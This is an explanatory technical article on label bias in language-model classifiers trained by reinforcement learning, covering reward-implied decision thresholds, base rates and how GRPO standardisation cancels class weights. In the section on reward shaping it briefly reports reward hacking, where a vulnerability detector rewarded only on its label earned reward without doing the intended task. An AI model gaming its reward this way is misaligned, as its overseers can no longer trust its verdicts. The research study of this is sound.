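# Label bias in classifiers trained by reinforcement learning: how rewards tilt verdicts and how skewed benchmarks show it

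## What label bias is and how classifiers are trained by reward

Label bias is a systematic tilt toward one verdict that neither the evidence in the cases nor the intended weight of each kind of error justifies. A verdict is the final label a classifier outputs for a case, such as safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report an example of this bias in *Critique to Verify*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to mark mathematical solutions true or false, and in one run the model came to mark nearly all of them false. Developers now train many language models to produce verdicts by giving a numerical reward for each right one. A model can earn more reward by getting better at telling the cases apart or by shifting its verdicts toward whichever one is rewarded more often, and developers cannot tell which happened from the total reward alone.

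### Classifiers that reason in text

An ordinary classifier takes in a case and returns a number, such as a 0.83 probability that a message is unsafe. Its operator picks a decision threshold, and the classifier labels a case positive when the probability of the positive class is above it. A generative classifier is a language model that takes the case as text, writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict. One example is the guard in *HazardAuditor* (2026), which checks the behaviour of AI agents that operate computers. It receives the record of an agent's actions as text, wrapped in markers that label it as untrusted input. It then writes a rationale and ends with "safe" or "unsafe", and downstream software acts on that verdict.

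Nobody sets a threshold here, but the model still has some probability of giving each verdict. A language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the same case can lead to different rationales and verdicts on different runs. The share of runs that end in "unsafe" estimates the model's probability of giving that verdict. Yang and colleagues' verifier, for example, writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the share that end in "true" becomes the solution's score. Taking the majority verdict over many runs amounts to setting a threshold of one half.

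Safety filters, also called guards, are one main use of these classifiers. *RSafe* (2025) describes a guard that reasons about content before classifying it. The guard in *GSPR* (2025) also names a risk category, and the one in *DynaGuard* (2025) checks a dialogue against rules the user supplies. The positive class is the one a classifier exists to flag. For all three guards, that is unsafe or rule-breaking material, and everything else is negative.

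Hallucination detectors flag statements in a generated answer that the source documents do not support. The detector in *SOPO* (2026) marks hallucinated spans of text, which are its positive class. Vulnerability detectors look for security flaws in source code. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, built theirs on flawed C and C++ functions and the patched versions of those functions, with "vulnerable" as the positive class. In verifying mathematical solutions, by contrast, Yang and colleagues count correct ones as positive, so "false" is the negative verdict.

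### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Any verdict on a case with a known label falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. In an invented example, a safety filter has judged 100 messages, 20 of which are truly unsafe.

| | Filter says unsafe | Filter says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Truly safe | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
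| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of cases that are actually positive, is 20%. Recall is the share of actual positives that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. Precision depends on the base rate of unsafe messages because it is calculated from both rows of the table, while recall and the false positive rate each use only one row.

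A classifier can have high precision but very poor recall for the same class. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each other class. Its "truck" labels are usually right, but it misses most trucks and labels many of them "automobile". It was trained without reinforcement learning, so an imbalanced training set is enough to bias a classifier. Training by reward adds other ways for bias to arise.

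### How reward trains a verdict

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Yang and colleagues found that they could not skip this stage. When they asked their untuned model for a critique, it sometimes repeated its instructions or the solution, so it produced few verdicts to reward. *DynaGuard* follows the usual order, with one pass of SFT over 80,000 examples and then reinforcement learning on 11,000.

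The reinforcement stage needs only correct labels, not example answers. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes the general method, which works as follows for a classifier. The trainer draws a batch of cases, and the current model writes several rollouts for each. A rollout is one sampled answer, including its reasoning. A program compares the verdict in each rollout with the known label and gives a reward, which in the simplest version is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The model is then updated to make rollouts with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable, and the next batch begins.

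The comparison can be very simple. Yang and colleagues use a text pattern to extract the boxed word at the end of the critique and check it against the label. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which describes a guard whose positive class is harmful input, uses a second language model to compare the whole output, including the explanation, with a reference answer. This takes more compute, but the developers had seen that a score based on shared keywords could be high for a rollout labelled "harmful" even when its explanation argued for "harmless".

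If a classifier receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is its accuracy on the training cases. *BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026) treats binary classification as choosing an action, 0 or 1, to maximise expected reward, though its own reward also depends on the model's confidence. This framing is useful, but the paper's headline gain of 40 to 60 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is harder to trust, because the fine-tuned models it compares against score between 51% and 56% on film-review sentiment, barely better than chance.

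Most of the classifiers described here learn through GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same case. The score is the advantage, the number that tells the training step how strongly to make a rollout more or less likely:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its reasoning models with this formula, using groups of 16 rollouts. Suppose a safety filter writes 16 rollouts about one unsafe message, and 12 of them end in "unsafe". The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the 12 right rollouts gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each of the 4 wrong ones gets about −1.73. The advantages sum to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. The training step raises the probability of the tokens in the 12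 right rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the 4 wrong ones. A cap limits how much the training objective can gain from moving the model further in any one update, and many setups add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

Some trainers leave out standardisation, the division by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues left it out, so their verifier drifted toward "false" without that step.

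If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that case in that round. This is common when there are few possible answers. In one analysis in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), rollouts gave different answers on only 21.9% of the training examples.

The other feature is that the advantage applies to the whole rollout, including the reasoning, although the reward depends only on the result. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lucky guess therefore gets the same credit as a sound argument, and that this misleads training most readily where the set of possible answers is small. They experimented on mathematics and search agents, not on classifiers, but a classifier with two verdicts has a very small answer set,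 and random guessing between them is right half the time.

Partly because of such worries, designers often reward more than a matching label. A shaped reward is one with class weights, partial credit or format bonuses. The format bonus is the mildest of these. *DeepSeek-R1* gives it the same weight as the accuracy reward and grants it when the reasoning sits between the right tags, and *RSafe* also adds one. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives its vulnerability detector 0.6 for the right verdict and up to 0.4 for citing the right evidence and naming the right type of flaw. The designers chose those weights so that a right verdict with no correct support still scores higher than a wrong one with perfect support.

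*SOPO* gives partial credit. The reward is 1 when the detector marks nothing in a text that contains no hallucination, and otherwise it is the F1 score of the marked spans, which is the harmonic mean of their precision and recall. *AdaGuard* (2026) likewise separates complete verdicts from partly correct ones. Class weights are the most direct kind of reward shaping. A designer might set a reward of 2 for catching an unsafe message and 1 for clearing a safe one, which in effect moves the decision threshold.

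Li and colleagues give the strongest argument for richer rewards. They compared several rewards for vulnerability detection, ranging from checking only the label to judging whether the model had found the root cause of the flaw. Checking only the label led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. They criticise the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself, since GRPO still consistently beat SFT in their experiments.

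Not all developers find reinforcement learning worthwhile. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that GRPO helped its guard model most when the model explained first and classified second. The product had to classify first, for speed, and its developers released a version trained by SFT alone.

### Telling label bias from its lookalikes

A skewed count of verdicts does not establish label bias, and a filter with the right count may still be unable to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. On the same 100 messages, a different invented filter flags 4 of the 20 unsafe messages and 16 of the 80 safe ones. Its 20 "unsafe" verdicts match the number of unsafe messages, but its recall and false positive rate are both 20%, so its verdict carries no information about the message. This filter discriminates poorly without being tilted toward either label, and moving its threshold would only change how many messages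 it flags at random.

Training can also change a classifier's tilt without making it better at telling the classes apart. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what Chinese prosecutors decided in 4,630 criminal cases. The four possible verdicts were prosecution and three grounds for dropping the case. Training with simple rewards for the right outcome either strengthened an existing leaning toward a target class or gave too little signal for the models to learn the difficult legal boundaries. Neither outcome made the models better at separating the classes in a way that generalised.

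Other tilts are deliberate. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) describes an ordinary statistical model that flags students at risk of failing a computing course, with failing students as the positive class and a base rate of 34.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, the model catches 87% of failing students with a precision of about 0.59. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would raise recall to about 92% and cut precision to about 0.50. That works out to flagging roughly 63 of every 100 students, nearly twice the number who fail. This heavy tilt is sensible if missing a student who needs help is much worse than offering help to one who doesn't.

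Label bias is a tilt toward one label that nobody chose and the evidence does not support. The confusion matrix alone cannot identify it, because a deliberate choice can produce the same numbers. Suppose the filter in the table above changes so that it catches 19 of the 20 unsafe messages and wrongly flags 25 of the 80 safe ones. The change is label bias if the operator wanted the old balance and the filter shifted during training because "unsafe" earned more reward, but not if the operator decided that a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm. In practice, developers often don't state how bad they consider each kind of error, so whether a given tilt counts as label bias is partly a matter of judgement.

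A classifier can also use the base rate without being biased. When a message is truly ambiguous and four in five messages are safe, "safe" is the better guess, provided that the classifier will keep receiving messages in that proportion and that the two kinds of error are equally bad.

A classifier can become biased toward either label. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, GRPO without class balancing produced too many verdicts for the majority class, and training collapsed on one imbalanced dataset. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, heavy SFT before reinforcement learning made the guard flag harmless inputs as harmful more often, which biased it toward the label that is usually rarer in ordinary traffic. Reinforcement learning then started from that fine-tuned model and penalized drift from it, so the penalty would tend to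 preserve some of the bias.

Vulnerability detectors can be biased toward either verdict, and *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) scores them on a signed index. Positive values mark a "paranoid" model, which produces many false positives, and negative values mark a "skeptical" one, which misses too many flaws.

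## How reward values set the decision threshold

A generative classifier has no threshold for an operator to set, but its rewards imply one. Each cell of the confusion matrix carries a reward: r_TP for a true positive, r_FP for a false positive, r_TN for a true negative and r_FN for a false negative. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, given everything the model can make out about it. The average reward for each verdict is then:

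"positive" earns p × r_TP + (1 − p) × r_FP

"negative" earns p × r_FN + (1 − p) × r_TN

Setting the first above the second and solving for p gives the rule for a positive verdict:

p > (r_TN − r_FP) / [(r_TN − r_FP) + (r_TP − r_FN)]

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on two differences in reward between a right and a wrong verdict, one for items whose true label is negative and one for items whose true label is positive.

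This rule comes from cost-sensitive learning, the study of classifiers whose errors have unequal costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it from the principle that a classifier should choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and Elkan preferred to count benefits because people make fewer bookkeeping mistakes that way. He also required both gaps to be positive. If a false alarm earns a higher reward than correctly clearing a case, the best policy is to flag everything.

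Suppose a safety filter receives a reward of +1 for any correct verdict, −1 for a false alarm and −5 for a missed unsafe message. The gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong verdict is 2 for safe messages and 6 for unsafe ones, so the threshold for flagging is 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. If a message has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the filter averages −0.4 by flagging it and −0.8 by clearing it, so it should flag the message even though the message is probably safe. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, the gaps are equal and the threshold is 0.5.

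In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card purchase. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves a fraudulent purchase, it loses the whole amount, and if it approves a legitimate one, it earns 2%. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of about 15% for a $100 purchase and about 4% for a $1,000 purchase, and the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is higher. The threshold can therefore differ from case to case if the rewards do.

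Only the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong verdict matters in each class, so two reward schemes can give different totals and still favour the same verdicts. Elkan criticises the cost table of a well-known German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a defaulter and 0 to a correct decision. He points out that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the customer would have defaulted, so both refusals should have the same entry. One could fix this by rewriting the table as rewards, with 0 for either refusal, −5 for a default and +1 for a repaid loan. The totals change, but the gaps are still 1 for good customers and 5 for defaulters, so under either table the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six.

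### Why the best policy gives one verdict every time

If a classifier is 60% sure that a message is unsafe, training by reward pushes it toward saying "unsafe" in all of its runs rather than in 60% of them. If it says "unsafe" in a share q of its runs, its average reward is q times the expected reward for saying "unsafe" plus (1 − q) times the expected reward for saying "safe". This is a straight line in q, so it is highest when q is 0 or 1. For example, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, always saying "unsafe" about this message is right 60% of the time, while saying it in 60% of runs is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

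*SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that picks from a set of options, also says that the 1/0 reward trains the answer but not the probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) adds that a model trained this way should end up overconfident. Both *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describe the problem as an incentive to guess. A classifier with two verdicts has to guess on hard cases anyway, so the problem there is that the 1/0 reward gives it no incentive to express uncertainty.

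This matters to anyone who uses the share of "unsafe" verdicts across runs as a score. After ideal training with the +1, −1 and −5 rewards, a message with a 26% chance of being unsafe would get "unsafe" in 16 runs out of 16, the same as a message with a 99% chance. Real training usually stops short of that, so the share may still carry some information about p, but the reward gives the model no incentive to preserve it.

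The rewards can also set the threshold higher than any probability the classifier produces. In one case in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023), the reward is −10 for wrongly choosing class 1 and +10 for correctly choosing class 0, which puts the threshold for class 1 at about 95%. The calibrated probability of class 1 never rose above 93%, so the best policy was never to choose it. Judged by its verdicts alone, the model would seem to have collapsed during training.

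### How the mix of training labels does the same thing

The probability p is not a property of the message alone. It also depends on how common unsafe messages are in the population the message comes from, and Bayes' rule shows how. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p):

odds that this case is positive = odds of a positive in the population × likelihood ratio

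The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a case like this one turns up among positives than among negatives. Elkan used Bayes' rule to work out how p changes with the base rate, assuming that the cases within each class stay the same. For a safety filter, that means unsafe messages become rarer or more common but look the same as before.

If half of the training messages for the filter with the 0.25 threshold were unsafe, the population odds in training were 1. A message at the threshold has odds of 1/3, so its likelihood ratio is also 1/3. If the operator then moves the filter to traffic in which 10% of messages are unsafe, the population odds are 1/9. The same message now has odds of 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27, which is a probability of 1/28, or about 3.6%.

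The filter still flags anything above that threshold, because nothing inside it has changed. Among 28 messages like this one, flagging them all would catch one unsafe message and raise 27 false alarms, for a total reward of −26, while clearing them all would earn 27 − 5 = +22. By the designer's own reward values, the filter now gives the wrong verdict on these messages. With equal rewards the shift is smaller but still large, and a message at the threshold would have a 10% chance of being unsafe. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct for this afterwards if the filter gives a numerical score, but not if it gives only a verdict.

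Unbalanced training labels shift the decision threshold just as unequal rewards do. Suppose 80% of the training messages are unsafe and the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The odds that a message is unsafe are then 4 to 1, so the filter maximizes its expected reward by flagging any message with a likelihood ratio above 1/4. It would flag a message even if its content were three times as likely to appear in a safe message as in an unsafe one. Training on balanced labels would produce the same threshold if the reward gap between correct and wrong verdicts were four times as large for unsafe messages as for safe ones.

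Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, state the general principle that class frequencies and error costs are interchangeable, so doubling the number of positives has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, reaches a matching result for evaluation. With two classes and no cost for correct verdicts, her normalised cost measure depends on a single ratio, in which each class's frequency multiplies the cost of getting that class wrong. Finding the threshold therefore requires the label counts as well as the reward function.

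The equivalence gives designers a second way to move a threshold. Elkan proved how many negative training examples to keep to change a learner's threshold from 0.5 to any other value. For a threshold of 0.25, the designer keeps every positive example and a third of the negatives.

He doubted that this would achieve much in practice. The mix of labels had little influence on how decision trees grew, and in Bayesian classifiers it changed only the estimated base rate. He advised training on the data as they come and applying the threshold afterwards. He did find that pruning reacts strongly to the mix. When all classes but one are rare, the standard C4.5 algorithm often prunes its tree to a single node that always gives the common class. His argument was about the learners of 2001 and doesn't establish how a language model trained by reward responds.

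### Class-weighted rewards before GRPO

Researchers were using rewards to counter unequal class sizes well before anyone trained guards with GRPO. Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The actions were the two labels. On the rare class, the reward was +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. On the common class, it was +λ or −λ, with λ between 0 and 1.

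The tests used film reviews and three collections of small pictures, with most of the positive class removed from the training data. For the film reviews, the positive class was favourable reviews, which made up half of the test set. The score was the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels negative.

| Positives per 100 negatives in training | Lin and colleagues' network | Ordinary training | Class-weighted loss | Adjusted threshold |
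|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.820 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.299 | 0.696 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.682 | 0.034 | 0.559 | 0.355 |

With balanced training data, reward training and ordinary training both scored 0.864. When the training data had 2 positive reviews for every 100 negative ones, the network with ordinary training recognised almost no positive reviews.

Lin and colleagues also tried values of λ from one-twentieth to twenty times the ratio of positives to negatives in the training data, and the network did best when λ equalled the ratio. The gaps are 2λ and 2, so the threshold is λ / (1 + λ), which at that setting equals the share of positives in the training data. A case at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 1, which on a balanced test set means a probability of one half, so the reward weight cancels the imbalance in the training labels. The G-mean gives both classes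 equal importance even on the unbalanced test sets, so it is highest at roughly the same setting. An operator who considers one error much worse than the other would need a different λ.

The formula explains only part of the table. Adjusting the threshold of an ordinary network moves the same dividing line, so in theory it should do about as well as reward training, but on the reviews it did far worse. On one of the picture sets, at the most extreme imbalance, it did slightly better (0.901 against 0.890). Part of the difference may arise because a training episode ended whenever the network mislabelled a case from the rare class, which Lin and colleagues say made the stored examples it learned from less skewed. The experiment is good evidence that λ matters, but weaker evidence that applying the weight through the reward is the best method.

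*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues, 2022) extended the scheme to more than two classes by making each class's reward inversely proportional to its number of training cases. One task was to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients at four English hospital trusts. The researchers adjusted every model's threshold to aim for 90% recall, and their method then had the best G-mean at three of the four trusts (at Oxford, 0.770 against 0.715 for an ordinary neural network). But its AUROC, the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, was lower than the ordinary network's at all four (0.861 against 0.877 at Oxford), so the method balanced the two errors better without separating the patients better.

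The second task was to sort intensive-care patients into five kinds of acute event. The reinforcement learning classifier had an average recall of 0.748, and boosted decision trees with class weights reached 0.744, so using reinforcement learning made little difference on this task. Both methods gained recall on the rare events and lost a little on the common ones.

A designer can set the ratio between two rewards by raising one or lowering the other. In *Balancing the Scales*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024) compared these two methods on 393,423 short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions. They wanted fairness between men and women within each profession, so "minority" here means the less common gender in a profession, such as male nurses. They measured unfairness as the typical difference in recall between the two genders, in percentage points.

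PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Without reward scaling, it gave 79.7% accuracy and a gap of 14.4 points. Lowering the majority's rewards reduced the gap to 9.9 points and accuracy to 74.6%, while raising the minority's rewards reduced the gap to 8.4 points and accuracy to 78.8%.

The two schemes set the same reward ratio within a single profession, so any difference the formula predicts must come from how they weight professions against each other. If about 90% of nurses are women and the designer cuts the reward for those women to a ninth, nurses as a whole count for less relative to an evenly split profession such as professor. Eshuijs and colleagues also suspect that PPO learns poorly where rewards are small. Supervised training with the same weights showed a much smaller difference in accuracy (79.3% against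 79.8%), which fits that suspicion.

These studies trained fairly small classifiers, and none used GRPO to train a language model to write out its verdicts. They also didn't divide the weighted rewards by a group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, and that division can cancel a class weight. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) leaves the division out of its group-based language-model training, where it weights rewards by how rare a topic area is.

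### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the model's estimate of p is accurate, which isn't true of many classifiers. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 even when it ranks the cases correctly. He recommended finding the threshold by experiment in such cases. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) did this for a filter whose positive class was vandalism, and the resulting threshold led to a lower penalty than the one from the formula. Once the penalty for a false alarm exceeded 30, the best threshold was 1, which made the filter useless.

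A model trained by reward never has to state p. It only has to learn which verdicts earn the most reward, but to do that well it still has to tell the cases apart. If it can't, p is the base rate for every case, and a small change in the rewards can flip all the verdicts at once. For example, suppose a filter can't distinguish safe from unsafe messages and is trained on data with 20% unsafe. With the −5 penalty for a miss, the threshold is 0.25 and the filter earns the most reward by clearing everything. If the penalty is raised to −9, the threshold drops to about 0.17 and the filter earns the most by flagging everything. Ling and Sheng make a related point about accuracy. When positives are 1% of the data and all errors count equally, calling everything negative is often the right thing to do. A weaker classifier's verdicts therefore depend more on the reward values and the label counts.

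The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which did not always happen with the biographies. The deep reinforcement learning models of Eshuijs and colleagues failed to recognise two very rare professions, although they did about as well as supervised training on most of the others. When the researchers weighted rewards by the inverse frequency of each combination of profession and gender, PPO's accuracy fell to 45.8%, compared with 72.1% for supervised training with the same weights. With LinUCB, a simpler algorithm, the weighting overcorrected, so that a model that had recognised female nurses better than male ones now recognised male nurses better.

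Language models can also stop short of the threshold for other reasons. If a model initially answers "safe" in 99% of its runs on an unsafe message, about 85% of its groups of 16 rollouts will be unanimous, and it will learn nothing about that message from those groups. If trainers penalize drift from a reference model, the penalty also keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. The rewards push the model toward the threshold in the formula, but a trained model can end up on either side of it.

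## What group-based training does to class weights

Standard GRPO usually violates the threshold formula's assumption that a bigger gap between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts gives a class more influence on training. All rollouts in a group answer the same case, so they share one true label. A group for an unsafe message can contain only true positives and false negatives, and a group for a safe message only true negatives and false positives. If the reward depends only on the verdict, each group has at most two reward values, and standardisation removes the effect of the gap's size.

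In a hypothetical example, a safety filter writes 8 rollouts about an unsafe message, and 6 of them are right. The designer first sets the reward for a miss to 0, then lowers it to −4 to penalize misses more.

| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "unsafe" (right) | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for "safe" (wrong) | 0 | −4 |
| Group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.43 | 2.17 |
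| Advantage of each right rollout | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of each wrong rollout | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The harsher penalty lowers the average reward in the training log, but it does not change the advantages at all.

In general, if k of G rollouts are right, each right one gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)). Neither expression contains a reward value. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the advantages. Some versions of GRPO use the sample standard deviation, given in *SPPO* (2026), which is slightly larger than the population standard deviation. The advantages in the example then become +0.54 and −1.62, again for any gap between the rewards.

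Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) met the same issue in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, where they wanted to multiply the rewards for each maths problem by a number that was larger for harder problems. They proved that standardisation cancels any positive multiplier shared by all of a prompt's rollouts. A class weight is such a multiplier, because all rollouts for a case have the same true label.

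The filter in the previous section, with rewards of +1, −1 and −5, was supposed to have a threshold of 0.25. Standard GRPO would train it exactly as if the reward for a miss were −1 instead of −5, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

### Ways to keep a weight

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages are then +0.25 and −0.75 for a gap of 1, and +1.25 and −3.75 for a gap of 5. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe leaving out this division as the difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. However, the name is not a reliable guide to what a program does. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, used a baseline labelled "DrGRPO" that divides by the standard deviation.

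Dropping the division seems to do little harm, at least in mathematics. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it neither helped nor hurt on maths problems with 0/1 rewards, and improved results where the rewards were noisy. But in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, the quarter that started out hardest reached a success rate of 0.99 after 150 steps with the division and 0.88 without it.

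A designer who wants to keep standardisation can multiply the standardised advantages by the weight, as Matrenok and colleagues do. GRPO's cap on each update doesn't alter this scaling, so a weight of 5 makes a case contribute exactly five times as much to the training objective. A related technique in hallucination detection scales advantages by class.

Matrenok and colleagues also suggest varying the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so that the model can drift further on some prompts than on others. Their proof that this is equivalent to weighting the reward treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't carry over directly to a classifier whose bias toward one label affects many cases at once.

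A class weight can also keep some of its effect when the rewards in a group take more than two values, as they can with format bonuses or partial credit. Suppose half of the 6 right rollouts and half of the 2 wrong ones earn a format bonus of 1. Among rollouts with the same formatting, a right verdict then has an advantage 1.51 higher than a wrong one if the reward gap between right and wrong verdicts is 1, and 2.25 higher if the gap is 5. Making the gap five times as large raises the difference in advantage by only about half, and no gap can raise it above 2.31, the difference when there is no bonus.

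The ceiling exists because standardisation fixes the total size of the advantages. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the squared advantages in a group with mixed rewards add up to almost exactly the number of rollouts. A larger verdict reward can increase the verdict's share of that total relative to the format bonus, but it can't increase the case's total. Once the model formats every rollout correctly, which SFT often achieves before reinforcement learning begins, the bonus is the same for every rollout and the class weight cancels completely.

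Models that state a probability instead of a verdict also get many different rewards within a group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses another problem that standardisation causes for these models, for yes/no outcomes that are partly random. The spread of rewards depends on which outcome occurred, so dividing by it unintentionally gives the two labels different weights. Without this division, the average advantage stays proportional to the true one.

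### A deliberate tilt in an advertising system

*AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the division to protect a class weight. The system places ads in conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. One component, the Opportunity Gate, decides whether to show ads, and its positive class is conversations where an ad would be suitable. The reward is +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a missed opportunity and −2 for showing an ad in an unsuitable conversation. They argue that a badly placed ad can harm users' trust, while a missed opportunity is usually less visible.

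The reward gaps are 2 for conversations that suit an ad and 3 for those that don't, so the formula puts the threshold at 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. Zuo and colleagues write H for the higher reward in a group, L for the lower one and k for the number of rollouts that earn H. They then compare the two ways of computing advantages:

with scaling: √((G − k)/k) for H, and −√(k/(G − k)) for L

without scaling: (H − L)(G − k)/G for H, and −(H − L)k/G for L

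With 6 of 8 rollouts right, the unscaled advantages are +0.50 and −1.50 when an ad is suitable, and +0.75 and −2.25 when it isn't. Scaling would give +0.58 and −1.73 in both cases. The gate's rewards also cover formatting and consistency with the guidelines, so scaling would have weakened the class weight but might not have removed it completely.

The designers chose this tilt and gave a reason for it, so it isn't label bias. If they had kept the scaling, the reward code would still have doubled the penalty for misplaced ads, but the doubling would have had little effect on training.

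The gate was trained on human-labelled conversations, 24,000 for SFT and 3,000 for GRPO. The comparison model was GPT-5, which received the task as a prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the model correctly labels as negative.

| Change relative to prompted GPT-5 | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | −17.19% | −75.42% | −4.09% |
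| SFT, then GRPO | 0.00% | −39.07% | +2.51% |

If all of these are relative changes, as the paper says, they imply that GPT-5 had a recall of about 95% and a false positive rate of about 12%. The gate's recall and false positive rate would then be about 79% and 3% after SFT, and about 95% and 7% after GRPO. GRPO, with its extra penalty for misplaced ads, therefore made the gate show more ads than it did after SFT, including more misplaced ones.

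That can still be the right correction, since SFT had made the gate very cautious. By these estimates and the designers' reward table, the final gate would earn more reward than the SFT version only if more than about 28% of conversations suit an ad.

Zuo and colleagues did not train a version that kept the scaling, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing it helped. A second model, which judges whether a particular ad is relevant, shifted in the opposite direction. SFT raised its false positive rate by 6.36% relative to GPT-5, while with GRPO it was 12.71% below GPT-5's. In both tasks, reinforcement learning undid a tilt that SFT had introduced, but equal rewards might have done the same. The algebra is a sound reason to drop the scaling when a reward carries class weights, but the results add little support.

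### How much each case counts

Even with equal rewards, cases differ in how strongly they move the model. Let ρ be a case's success rate, the share of its rollouts that are correct. Under GRPO, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ), and multiplying by their share gives a total push of √(ρ(1 − ρ)). The wrong rollouts produce an equal total push away from their answers. Without standardisation, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − ρ, so the total is ρ(1 − ρ). Heckel and colleagues call these totals effective prompt weights.

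| Success rate ρ | Effective weight under GRPO | Effective weight without standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The weights are symmetric, so a case the model gets right 5% of the time counts as much as one it gets right 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick show that, for a group of any size, a GRPO update on one case is exactly the standard deviation times a direction that points away from the wrong rollouts and toward the right ones.

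Only the ratios within each column matter, because the learning rate can absorb an overall difference in scale. A case with a 99% success rate has a fifth of the influence of an evenly split case under GRPO, but only a twenty-fifth without standardisation. Bay and Yearick calculated that, in a set of 215,608 maths problems, those with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total influence under GRPO and 13.9% without standardisation, if groups were very large. In their simulation with groups of 8, the difference was much smaller (17.0% against 14.3%).

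*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that, as a result, sub-populations in the training data with very high or very low success rates contribute less to training, even when they have as many examples as the rest. A classifier's two labels divide its data into sub-populations, so 1,000 safe messages and 1,000 unsafe ones can have very different influence on training.

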